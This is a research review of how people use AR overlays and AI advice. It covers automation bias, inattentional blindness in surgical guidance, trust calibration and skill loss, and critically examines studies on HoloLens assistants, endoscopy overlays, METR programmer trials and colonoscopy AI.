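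There is still some evidence that the overlay changed how people approached the advice. With the map, 22 of the 32 participants said they usually made their own choice before looking at the AI's. With the overlay, people more often started from the AI's suggestion, and several said they found it more convincing because it appeared as a realistic object in the building. Overlay users took longer to decide overall, about 13.0 seconds compared with 12.1, but they had to turn around to find the machines. When Liu and colleagues subtracted the time it took to find the first two machines, overlay users with AI advice were 0.85 seconds faster than map users. There was no such difference without AI. Liu and colleagues interpret the faster decisions as a sign of less careful thought. However, they did not subtract any time for the map, where finding two machines also takes a moment, so part of the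 difference may come from the method.

### Soldiers and camouflaged targets

Researchers working with soldiers around 2000 had already asked whether realistic displays make people more trusting. In Yeh and Wickens's *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets in the terrain below. The display marked some of the targets, and the marks were right either every time or 75 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied how realistic the terrain looked.

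In the dissertation *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones. Greater realism did not directly affect trust, but it did affect performance because targets were harder to see in a detailed scene. Controlling the view, rather than just watching it, also had no direct effect on trust, but it made the task more demanding, which changed how people performed when the cues were unreliable.

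These findings favour the explanation based on difficulty. They are also a reason to be cautious about what Liu and colleagues' participants said in interviews. People who find a display hard to read may follow its advice because they can't easily judge it, and afterwards say they followed it because the display looked real. However, sixteen soldiers are too few to rule out a modest effect of realism on trust.

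Warden and colleagues cite the 2001 experiment as evidence that soldiers followed wrong cues more often in a headset than on a handheld display. They describe its cues as 85 per cent reliable. The experiment's published abstract gives 75 per cent, describes a comparison of realistic and less realistic images, and does not mention a handheld display. Warden and colleagues may have meant a later study by the same group, *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003), which compared a headset with a handheld display.

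In that study, people searched for hidden targets while doing a monitoring task, with information shown on either a helmet-mounted or a handheld display. When the display showed little else, people were better at finding cued targets with the helmet display because they spent less time looking back and forth. When it also showed irrelevant information, they found fewer targets with the helmet display than with the handheld one, and the gap grew with the amount of information they had to inspect. Clutter in a headset, unlike clutter on a handheld screen, can cover the scene the wearer needs to see to check the advice.

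### When wearers check less

None of these experiments compared how much people checked when the same advice and evidence appeared in their view and when they appeared elsewhere. Warden and colleagues came closest with the arrow and the map, and found almost no difference. Liu and colleagues found a large difference, but their overlay also made the evidence harder to read. The claim that people trust advice more because it appears in front of them is therefore too simple.

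Wearers check advice in their view less effectively when it takes them straight to one object and the evidence against that object is somewhere else. In the brick searches, that evidence was in the student's memory or spread among dozens of other objects. In the university building, overlapping figures and misleading distances obscured it. AR cues often create this situation because they are meant to save the wearer from consulting the manual or looking at the alternatives.

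The type of error also affects whether the wearer notices it. A mechanic can easily see that an arrow is wrong if it points to empty air or to a bolt already removed, but may not notice if it marks the bolt next to the right one, especially if the two are identical. Recognition systems are likely to make the second kind of mistake because they confuse things that look alike.

Raikwar suggests that showing two cues together might reduce automation bias. Warden found no such benefit in experiments, but both cues came from one system and indicated the same place. An arrow with a picture of the correct part or its serial number beside it would be more promising, because the wearer could check the indicated part without relying on memory. The picture would need to come from the work order or the engineering file, because a system that had misidentified the part could otherwise display a picture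 that matched its mistake. Liu and colleagues propose making people think before they can accept the advice, a method known as cognitive forcing. This could help a wearer who has the evidence and isn't using it, but it would do little for one who lacks the evidence, such as someone who can't see how long the queue is.

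## Whether overlays hide what they do not mark

A mechanic can check whether an overlay's arrow marks the right bolt, but that check won't show whether the hose beside the bolt is leaking. A mechanic who misses the leak hasn't accepted wrong advice, because the display showed nothing about the hose. More reliable arrows would not prevent this mistake, and might encourage the mechanic to look at little else.

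### Missing something in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on a task. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how often players in white shirts pass a ball. About half of the viewers don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews the medical research on inattentional blindness. In one experiment, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths, and 20 of them missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. More than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists were not using AR, so such misses can happen without an overlay. The question for this section is whether an overlay makes them more common.

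Failing to notice an object counts as inattentional blindness only if the object was completely unexpected. Someone who knows that a hazard might appear will keep some attention free for it, which psychologists call divided attention. The need for surprise makes the research slow, because each participant can be surprised only once. After being asked about one unexpected object, people look out for others.

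### Surgeons and the unexpected screw

Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, tested whether overlays make surgeons miss more. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope, a camera on a thin tube, to a target inside a model cadaver. Seventeen saw the ordinary camera picture. The other 15 also saw outlines of hidden structures, such as the optic nerves and carotid arteries, drawn on the picture. The model also contained two things nobody had mentioned, a loose screw and an optic nerve hanging into the sinus.

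The overlay group steered more accurately, but only one of its 15 members noticed either the screw or the nerve, compared with 12 of 17 in the other group. If the overlay had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

This comparison can't separate the effect of the overlay from that of having any guidance. In a second experiment, the same researchers gave all 50 participants navigation information. Half saw it drawn on the camera picture and half saw it on a second monitor. The two groups steered equally well. Eight of the 25 with the overlay noticed the screw, compared with 15 of the 25 with the second monitor. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so this is only weak evidence that the position of the guidance matters. Just one person in either group noticed the nerve, which may have been harder to see than in the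 first experiment.

Marcus and colleagues asked 50 medical students and junior doctors, none with endoscopic experience, to find a bulging artery in a model head, and recorded whether they noticed an unexpected object, a surgical clip. Ten people had no guidance, ten had three views of the brain on a separate screen, and 30 had one of three kinds of overlay. Every kind of guidance made people faster and more precise, but also more likely to miss the clip.

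Hughes-Hallett and colleagues did not find that overlays hide what they do not mark. They showed 73 surgeons and surgical residents a video of an operation, with or without an overlay. A swab was visible at the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. About nine in ten people noticed the suture whichever version they saw, and the overlay made little difference to how many noticed the swab.

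| Experiment | Display | Unexpected object | People who noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | No guidance | Screw or nerve | 12 of 17 |
| | Overlay | Screw or nerve | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon's second experiment | Guidance on second monitor | Screw | 15 of 25 |
| | Overlay | Screw | 8 of 25 |
| Marcus and colleagues | No guidance | Clip | 9 of 10 |
| | Guidance on separate screen | Clip | 4 of 10 |
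| | Solid overlay | Clip | 2 of 10 |
| | Wire-mesh overlay | Clip | 4 of 10 |
| | See-through overlay, shown on demand | Clip | 4 of 10 |
| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues | No overlay | Swab | 7 of 24 |
| | Wire-frame or solid overlay | Swab | 12 of 49 |

How busy people were did make a difference in the last experiment. Some participants had to count the movements of two surgical instruments, while the others just watched. Three of the 39 who were counting noticed the swab (8 per cent), compared with 16 of the 34 who were not (47 per cent). Counting had no effect on whether people noticed the suture, which was in the middle of the picture.

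Hughes-Hallett and colleagues suggest that Dixon's overlay users missed more because they were busy keeping a tracked probe in view of a camera while they steered. This plausibly explains the first experiment. It explains the second less well, because both groups were using navigation and there was still a gap between them, although an uncertain one.

The results may also differ because the surgeons watching the video had no use for the overlay, since they weren't operating and nobody had asked them to find anything with it. People may attend to an overlay much more closely when they need it to do their job. The groups were also small enough that the overlay could have lowered the share of people who noticed the swab by 20 percentage points without the researchers detecting it.

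### Two objects and four questions

Hults and colleagues accept that surgeons with guidance miss more, but doubt that these experiments show inattentional blindness is the reason. Three of the four experiments used two unexpected objects at once. A person who spots a screw may start looking for other unusual things, so the second object is no longer unexpected. Two objects also give people two chances to notice something.

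Both problems would raise the number of people who notice an object, but they apply with and without an overlay, so they can't easily explain the gap between 12 in 17 and 1 in 15. The figures also imply that only two of the 17 people with the ordinary picture noticed both objects, and that most of those who spotted one missed the other.

The scoring is a more serious weakness. Dixon and colleagues asked four questions, beginning with whether the participant had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had noticed a screw. Only four of the 32 participants reported anything unusual, but 13 said they had seen the screw or the nerve when asked directly. At least nine people either saw the object and didn't think it worth mentioning, or said yes to a leading question. Nobody asks about the screw in a real operation, so the answers to the open question are probably a better guide to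 what a surgeon would do. By that measure, nearly everyone failed, including most of those without an overlay.

The samples are also very small for experiments that get only one result from each person. In Marcus and colleagues' groups of ten, each person accounts for ten percentage points, so the differences between the three overlays mean very little. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 30 per cent, researchers would need about 93 people in each group, far more than any of the four experiments had.

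For the same reason, they provide little evidence about whether experience helps. Dixon and colleagues found no difference between surgeons and trainees, but the subgroups were tiny. Research without AR has had mixed results. In a simulated traffic stop, a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58 per cent of trainees. But when medical students and anaesthesiologists watched a video of an operation, 83 per cent of the students noticed the patient's head move, compared with only 42 per cent of the anaesthesiologists. Hults and colleagues suggest that training helps mainly by teaching people what to expect, in which case it would help less with a hazard that nobody anticipated.

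### Pilots, drivers and images that pop up

Many aircraft and cars also have a form of AR called a head-up display, which shows information such as speed or a route on the windscreen or on a piece of glass in front of the pilot or driver. Cardenas (2026), in *Effects of Head Mounted Display Clutter, Transparency, and Optical Distance*, writes that head-worn versions are attractive because they keep the operator's "eyes out" on the scene, where the hazards are.

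As the radiologists showed, people can look towards a hazard without noticing it. Hults and colleagues cite research in which pilots with head-worn displays kept closer to their flight path but were more likely to miss critical, unexpected events. They also cite a study in which drivers with an AR head-up display were less likely to see pedestrians crossing the road. Both results resemble Dixon's, but drivers should always partly expect pedestrians, so the driving result is a failure of divided attention.

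An image can also hide an event by appearing at the same moment. People usually notice a sudden change because it catches the eye. If something else flashes up at the same instant, they may miss the change even while looking for it. Psychologists call this change blindness. Kitamura, Kinosada and Shinohara (2019), in *Monocular Presentation Attenuates Change Blindness During the Use of Augmented Reality*, give the example of a child who runs into the road just as an AR image appears in front of the driver.

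Their experiment alternated two versions of a photograph, with a grey AR rectangle appearing between them, until the participant found the difference. People needed more alternations when both eyes saw the rectangle, and a brighter rectangle made the task harder. When only one eye saw it, the other still had a clear view of the change, and people did about as well as those who saw no rectangle. A grey rectangle is a much cruder interruption than an arrow or a line of text, so the experiment is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how often it would happen on the road.

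### Clutter and the cost of looking away

People without an overlay often have to get the same information from a monitor or tablet, and they can't watch the scene while they look at it. *A Wearable Navigation Display can Improve Attentiveness to the Surgical Field* (Stewart and Billinghurst, 2016) tested how this affects what people notice. Twelve people placed a tool on a plastic thigh bone, following guidance on a monitor 1.5 metres away or on a small see-through display worn over one eye. They also had to press a button whenever they saw red lights come on in the bone. The lights brightened gradually over three seconds, because a sudden flash could have caught people's attention at the edge of their vision.

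People took 3.78 seconds on average to respond to the lights with the monitor, 2.63 with the display just above the eye and 2.24 with the display directly in front of it. The guidance did not mark the lights, so here a display in the wearer's view made people better at noticing something else. They placed the tool slightly less accurately with the wearable displays, by about a tenth of a millimetre and half a degree. The result shows that a wearer can keep watch for an expected event, but not that they would notice an unexpected one, because the participants knew the lights would come on and saw them every few seconds.

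*Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) compared the two costs more directly. Forty-nine students looked through a HoloLens 2 headset at a landscape photograph and a map. The map was either laid over the photograph or placed right next to it. In some trials the students searched the landscape for a camouflaged target, such as an enemy tank. In others they answered a question about the map, such as which of two mountains was higher.

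Students averaged 7.90 seconds with the overlay and 7.45 with the images side by side. With the overlay, they made more mistakes searching the landscape but fewer reading the map. The researchers had made sure that the map did not cover any targets, so the extra mistakes came from the map interfering with the search, not from hidden tanks. Warden and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a biological tendency to prioritize whatever is closer to the body.

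In their discussion, they write that the headset eliminated the harm to performance that an earlier experiment had found with the overlay on a flat screen, but their own results don't support this. The overlay still slowed people by almost half a second, about as much as on the flat screen, and still led to more mistakes in the landscape. Showing the map at a different depth from the scene may have helped people read the map, but it did not stop the map from interfering with the search.

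Students also became slower and less accurate as the images became more cluttered. In the landscape searches, a cluttered map always came with a cluttered landscape, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the difficulty. The comparison between the overlaid and side-by-side maps is better evidence, but it favours the separate map because the two images touched and students hardly had to look away. A separate map would put a soldier who has to look down at a tablet at a greater disadvantage.

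In surgery, guidance beside the camera picture can work better than guidance laid over it. In *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance*, a 2019 trial, 36 experienced surgeons removed gallbladders in a simulator. One group had an overlay, another had guidance alongside the camera picture, and a third had none. The simulator aligned the overlay perfectly, which isn't yet possible in a living patient. Surgeons with either kind of guidance caused fewer perforations and serious complications than those without any, and those with side-by-side guidance caused the fewest. Surgeons found the overlay more distracting and took longer over one delicate part of the dissection with it. The trial did not include an unexpected object, but its results cover the harm from all the surgeons' mistakes.

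Reports from real operations are more favourable, but they don't measure whether surgeons overlooked anything. *The Role of Virtual and Augmented Reality in Transsphenoidal Surgical Approaches*, a 2026 review, covers operations that reach the base of the brain through the nose, close to the structures in Dixon's model. In one series of 165 patients, AR improved the surgeons' orientation without disrupting their work. In another, of 15 patients, the system scored an average of 4.7 out of 5 for effectiveness. Birlo, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, reviewed 91 papers on surgical headsets and found a lack of clinical studies showing a benefit. They warn that even an accurate overlay could slow a surgeon's response to bleeding.

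### Using AR to redirect attention

A system that can detect a hazard can point the wearer towards it. In *A Study on Improving Attention Redirection in Complex Systems Using Augmented Reality Cues*, Peillard, Cunin and colleagues (2024) tested this as a remedy for attentional tunnelling, by which they mean attention that stays on one thing longer than it should, given what the person might miss elsewhere.

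Eighteen people stood at a large touchscreen and handled a stream of requests from simulated drones moving around its centre. Occasionally, a faint halo appeared around a red disk in one of the four corners, and they had five seconds to press the disk. Missing an alert lost them five points, while a drone task was worth only one. Throughout, they wore an AR headset that showed a line leading to the active alert, a small map of the four corners, or nothing.

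| AR cue | Alerts missed | Time to respond to an alert | Drone tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 3.45 seconds | 18.7% |
| Small map | 12.0% | 2.71 seconds | 15.9% |
| Line | 9.8% | 2.51 seconds | 15.9% |

Each person faced about 100 alerts in ten minutes, and the line reduced the number they missed from about 29 to about ten. It did not make them neglect the drones, and they rated the work as less effortful and less frustrating with it. People missed about as many alerts with the map as with the line, but they responded slightly faster with the line.

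This is good evidence that AR can direct attention to the right place as well as away from it. It doesn't contradict the surgical experiments, because the participants expected the alerts and the cues marked every one of them. A fairer test of the danger would leave a few alerts unmarked and measure whether people missed more of those than they did without any cues. In Yeh's experiments with military personnel, which came close to this test, cues drew attention away from unexpected targets. Warden's later search experiments showed only a trend towards missing an important target that had no cue.

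A warning system could therefore protect people from the hazards it detects while leaving them more exposed to the rest. A delivery driver whose glasses usually mark steps and kerbs may look less carefully for ice, which the glasses do not mark.

### Clutter, workload or the pull of guidance

Workload is the best-supported of the possible causes. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues varied how busy people were separately from what the display showed, and the share who noticed the swab fell from 47 to 8 per cent as people got busier. Laboratory experiments on inattentional blindness have also found that people miss more when the task gets harder, even if the picture stays the same.

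Busy people miss things, but that explains why people with guidance miss more than people without it only if the guidance makes them busier. AR doesn't always do so. Peillard and colleagues found that it reduced workload, whereas a driving study cited by Stewart and Billinghurst found higher workload with a head-up display than with a screen to the side. Where an overlay is awkward to use, as Dixon's may have been, workload could account for much of the harm.

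Clutter clearly makes a difficult target harder to find in a scene, but it explains the surgical results less well. Participants in Marcus and colleagues' study were about as likely to miss the clip when the guidance was on a separate screen, where it covered nothing, as when it was overlaid on the scene. In Hughes-Hallett and colleagues' video, the overlay added clutter but had no measurable effect.

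The remaining explanation is that guidance draws attention to the places it marks, whether it appears on an overlay or a separate screen. People with guidance can go straight to the target, without the looking around that might lead them to come across a clip or a screw. This would explain why the separate screen was no better than the overlays, and why an overlay did no harm when people were only watching a video. This explanation fits the surgical experiments better than clutter does, but none of them tested it separately from workload. If it is right, moving the guidance from a headset to a tablet would do little to help a mechanic notice the leaking hose.

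The harm from overlooking unmarked hazards depends on how common those hazards are. Every participant in the surgical experiments encountered an unexpected object, so the danger looks more frequent than it would be at work. Suppose one job in 200 involves a hazard that the display doesn't mark, and guidance raises the chance of missing it by 30 percentage points. The guidance would then cause one extra missed hazard in about 670 jobs. It would still be worth using if it prevented more than one equally serious mistake over the same number of jobs. That is much harder to achieve when the missed hazard is another aircraft on the runway than when it is a leaking hose that someone will find the next day.

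## Whether trust follows how reliable the system is

How closely a wearer checks an arrow probably depends in part on how reliable they think the system is. If people judged reliability accurately, they would check a poor system often and a good one rarely, and automation bias would do little harm.

### Calibrated trust

John Lee and Katrina See set out the standard account of calibrated trust in 2004. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and it stays calibrated only if it changes as the system gets better or worse. Overtrust means trusting the system more than its abilities justify, and undertrust means trusting it less than they justify.

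A person's trust in a system can match its average reliability and still be a poor guide to when to check it. Suppose a headset identifies 95 per cent of common bolts correctly but only 60 per cent of rare ones. If six bolts in seven are common, it is right 90 per cent of the time overall. A mechanic who trusts it to be right 90 per cent of the time on every bolt will check the common ones too often and the rare ones too little. Lee and See used the term "resolution" for the ability to tell such cases apart.

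Calibration is hard to test with the usual questionnaires because no score on a 1-to-5 trust scale is the correct one for a system that is 81 per cent accurate. Researchers can check whether ratings fall when the system gets worse and rise when it improves, or ask people to estimate its accuracy as a percentage and compare that with the true figure.

### An AR assistant that made its mistakes early

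Rejc tracked trust ratings while people operated a juice-mixing machine. Participants wore a HoloLens 2 headset that showed visual cues on the machine and a manual beside it. They completed three tasks, each with 16 to 18 steps, such as connecting the right parts.

In the first study, 18 of the 36 participants could also ask a language-model assistant for instructions, which were always accurate. Their trust in AI averaged 3.51 out of 5 after the first task and 3.56 after the third. These steady ratings are consistent with trust that follows reliability, since the assistant's accuracy didn't change. But the 18 people without the assistant gave almost the same ratings, 3.49 and 3.66, so the questionnaire may have measured a general attitude to AI more than a judgement of the assistant.

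The second study had 18 new participants, all of whom used the assistant. Rejc altered the assistant's source text so that the assistant gave wrong instructions for three of the 16 steps in the first task. The errors were plausible, but the manual in the headset was still correct, and the relevant page appeared next to the assistant's answer. In the second and third tasks, the assistant was always right. Nobody told the participants about these changes.

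Eleven of the 18 followed at least one wrong instruction. As a group, the 18 followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions they received, or 39 per cent.

| Average trust in AI (out of 5) | Before the tasks | After task 1 (three errors) | After task 2 (no errors) | After task 3 (no errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed at least one wrong instruction (11 people) | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Followed none (7 people) | 2.98 | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.17 |

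Trust fell after the errors and did not recover when they stopped, even though the assistant's instructions had by then been right for 47 of the 50 steps. This is only mild evidence of poor calibration, because the participants couldn't know that the errors had ended for good, and some caution after two error-free tasks was reasonable.

The drop was larger among the people who followed no wrong instructions, as one would expect if they had spotted the errors, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Rejc also compared the two studies and found that trust after the first task was much lower in the second study (2.63 against 3.51). Participants in the second study were already less trusting before they saw any errors, which accounts for nearly half of that gap.

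People who reported more trust after the first task tended to have followed more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). But Rejc asked for this rating after the errors, so people who had caught one had a reason to report less trust than people who had missed them all. The correlation could therefore have arisen even if trust had no effect on what people did. Scores on a second questionnaire, about trust in language models, barely changed from task to task and had a correlation of only 0.17 with over-reliance, although its questions did not measure one thing very consistently.

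The thesis also links higher trust to poorer performance, based on a correlation of −0.76 between over-reliance and performance. Part of that correlation follows by definition, because a person who follows a wrong instruction gets that step wrong. In the first task, people who followed wrong instructions completed 69 per cent of the steps correctly, compared with 94 per cent for the others. The errors made by following those instructions would account for about half of that difference.

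Eye tracking offers some evidence that people who trust the assistant more check its answers less. Participants with more trust spent longer looking at the assistant's answers and less time on the manual (both correlations were about 0.3 in size), which Rejc interprets as less verification. The statistical tests seem to have treated three readings from each of 18 people as readings from 54 different people, which would make the evidence for the link look stronger than it is.

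Time spent on the manual was also unrelated to whether people followed the wrong instructions. In the first task, people who followed at least one wrong instruction looked at the manual for an average of 333 seconds, compared with 289 seconds for those who followed none. Some people may have had the correct page in front of them without noticing that it contradicted the assistant.

### Tags that drift, shake and freeze

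When a tag floats beside its object instead of on it, the error is easier to notice than a plausible mistake in a written instruction. In *Investigating the relationships between user behaviors and tracking factors on task performance* (2024), Gottsacker, Choudhary and colleagues at the University of Central Florida tested how people respond to faults like misplaced tags. They projected a desert scene onto four walls, with ten groups of simulated people sitting ten metres away. Participants wore a see-through headset that showed a tag above each head, and had to find and select the right person.

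The researchers shifted the tags sideways by one or two degrees, or made them jitter around the correct position. One degree at ten metres is about 17 centimetres, which can be enough to make a tag seem to belong to the person in the next seat. The 18 participants whose data they analysed made more mistakes and reported less trust with each added degree, so for this kind of fault, trust changed in the right direction.

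Furuya, Gottsacker and colleagues simulated a poor network connection in a 2026 follow-up with 20 participants, *User Performance and Trust with Network-Connected Augmented Reality Head-Worn Displays*. The simulated people now walked back and forth at up to two metres per second, so their tags trailed behind them by up to two metres for each second of delay. Dropouts made the tags freeze. Both faults slowed participants down, caused more mistakes and lowered their ratings of the system.

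People could tell that something was wrong with the display, but as the faults got worse, their ratings did not track the decline in performance. Furuya and colleagues conclude that people's impressions of network faults are poorly calibrated to the real effects. Gottsacker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which participants considered jitter the most harmful tracking error but their performance did not support this.

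Neither Florida study shows whether people who trust AR less also rely on it less, because the researchers told participants which strategy to use, such as using only the tags, or looking at the tags first and then confirming with the real scene. This was a sensible way to measure the drawbacks of each strategy. When the tags were off by one or two degrees, using them alone gave the worst results. But participants told to use the tags had to do so even if they had lost all trust in them.

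### Judging one's own work with AI

People can calibrate their trust from experience only if they can tell when the work has gone well. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; later published in Computers in Human Behavior) tested whether they can, using 20 logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. In the first of two experiments, 246 people answered the questions with help from ChatGPT. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5.

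The researchers also asked participants how many questions ChatGPT would get right on its own, which is close to measuring calibration directly. The true figure was 13.65. Participants guessed 16.5 before they started and 17.7 afterwards, so working through 20 questions with the system made their estimates less accurate. The spread of the answers suggests that a few people gave impossible numbers above 20, but estimates also rose in groups with a narrower spread. Participants apparently never learned which of their answers were right, so they had little information to correct their estimates.

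The second experiment added a group without AI and promised everyone a bonus for estimating their own score accurately.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate of correct answers | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |

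In the study's second experiment, people overestimated their scores just as much without AI as with it. This result does not support Dolan's (2025) description of the study, in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, as evidence that AI distorts people's ability to judge their performance. The first experiment did find a larger bias with AI, but only by comparing its participants with people from someone else's earlier study.

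Newer evidence also suggests that AI has no special effect on how well people predict their own scores. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. They tended to guess too low, by 0.93 of a question in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI only. The differences between groups could have been due to chance.

In the law-test experiment, people's confidence in their wrong answers did differ with and without AI, by about ten points out of 100. With or without AI, their confidence was also a poor guide to which answers to recheck, which is a problem of resolution. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the chance that they were more confident in the right one was 62 per cent with AI and 61 per cent without, where guessing would give 50.

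Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* found that people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments. The paper emphasizes this result, but the effect is small and relies on people's own accounts of their expertise.

### Programmers who felt faster

People can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe. The programmers worked on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.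 The effect on time was

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The programmers predicted an S of −24 per cent, and after the trial they believed it had been −20 per cent. The measured value was +19 per cent. In other words, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the programmers' estimate implied 48.

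The measured times were also self-reported, since the programmers recorded how long they spent on each task. These records showed a slowdown that was absent from their overall impression. It is much easier to say how long a task took than how long it would have taken without AI, because nobody does the same task both ways. Self-reports may therefore be fairly reliable about what happened but poor for comparing it with what would have happened otherwise.

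The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI and 57 programmers. The ten who had been in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI than without it, and the 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. They probably understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

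In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including programmers and researchers, how much AI was helping them. The median respondent said it made them three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR also examined the claims of seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work in only two cases, and judged both claims exaggerated. The typical answers may also be too high, but without measured results from the same people there is no way to tell by how much.

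### What workers say about their own checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied trust and checking together in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said, for each, whether they had thought critically and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves. They reported critical thinking in 59 per cent of the tasks. For many, this meant checking the output. Of the participants, 125 described testing it against clear criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources.

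In a survey by Lee and colleagues, people were less likely to report critical thinking on tasks for which they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely to report it when they had more confidence in their own ability. The survey also measured general trust in generative AI, but the paper does not list it among the main factors associated with critical thinking. Confidence in the AI on a particular task seems to be more closely related to critical thinking than general trust in AI is.

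The survey did not record whether the AI's output was right, so the result does not show that people relied on it too much. They may have checked less on tasks that the AI does well, which would be calibrated trust. It is also unclear whether doubt led people to check. They reported both from memory, and remembering that they had checked a piece of work might have led them to say they had doubted it.

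A survey can still capture things that an observer would miss. If a worker sends out an AI's draft unchanged, an observer can't tell whether they read it carefully or didn't read it at all. Participants also gave reasons for not thinking critically, such as lacking the time or not knowing the subject well enough to improve on the AI's answer. An employer would deal with those two problems differently, but a count of accepted errors would not distinguish them.

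### When trust ratings predict reliance

A trust rating is most likely to predict reliance if people give it before seeing the advice, if it concerns the task at hand, and if they are free to reject the advice and able to do the work another way. None of these studies met all of those conditions. Rejc's participants could reject the advice, but they gave the rating associated with over-reliance afterwards. The workers in Lee and colleagues' survey gave ratings for particular tasks, but only in retrospect.

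Ratings are likely to fail when people rely on a system because they have no good alternative. Liu and colleagues' X-ray overlay, for example, led people to accept more wrong advice than the map did but left them just as confident.

Trust ratings are also misleading when errors are hard to see. Trust fell when augmented reality tags visibly drifted, but people who worked with ChatGPT on logic questions came to think more highly of it even though it got a third of the questions wrong. If workers rate a headset highly, it may be working well, or they may not be noticing its mistakes.

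An employer would learn more by asking mechanics how many of the next 100 arrows they expect to be wrong than by asking them to rate their trust. Mechanics could give separate estimates for common and rare jobs, and the employer could compare these with inspection records. If mechanics expect two errors on rare jobs and inspectors find ten, the employer learns where trust is too high and by how much, which an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 wouldn't show.

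## Whether skills fade or grow with assistance

Inspection records show how often mechanics make mistakes while wearing a headset, but finding out how they would manage without it requires taking the headset away. Researchers have similarly taken assistance away from doctors, programmers, schoolchildren and management consultants. Their studies address three separate questions: whether experts lose a skill they already had, whether learners fail to gain one, and whether assistance can teach.

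### Taking the aid away

Good results with an aid don't answer any of these questions, because the aid may be doing the work. The relevant measure is how people's unaided performance changes:

effect on skill = change in unaided score among people who used the aid − change over the same period among people who did not

Researchers need a comparison group because people's skills change even without assistance. Suppose doctors who use AI go from finding adenomas in 30 per cent of unaided examinations to 32 per cent over a year, while doctors who never had it go from 30 to 35. The doctors with AI have improved, but they are three points behind where they would have been without it. Beginners start with little or no skill, so researchers can randomly assign them to learn with or without the aid and compare their unaided scores at the end.

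People's scores without an assistant depend on effort as well as ability. Someone who has just lost an assistant may do badly because they have forgotten how to do the task, never learned it, or now find it a chore to do by hand. These scores also don't measure how well people catch the assistant's mistakes while using it.

### Experienced doctors working without AI

Hardly anyone has run this test on experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling among clinicians in only one study.

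*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics installed polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

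Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). If nothing had changed, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 110. The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to turn into cancer, was nearly identical in both periods.

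The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31 per cent lower odds of detecting an adenoma. But they could not adjust for every other way in which patients from the waiting lists might differ, or for how rushed the doctors were. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also lacks withdrawal times, which could have shown whether the doctors were spending less time looking.

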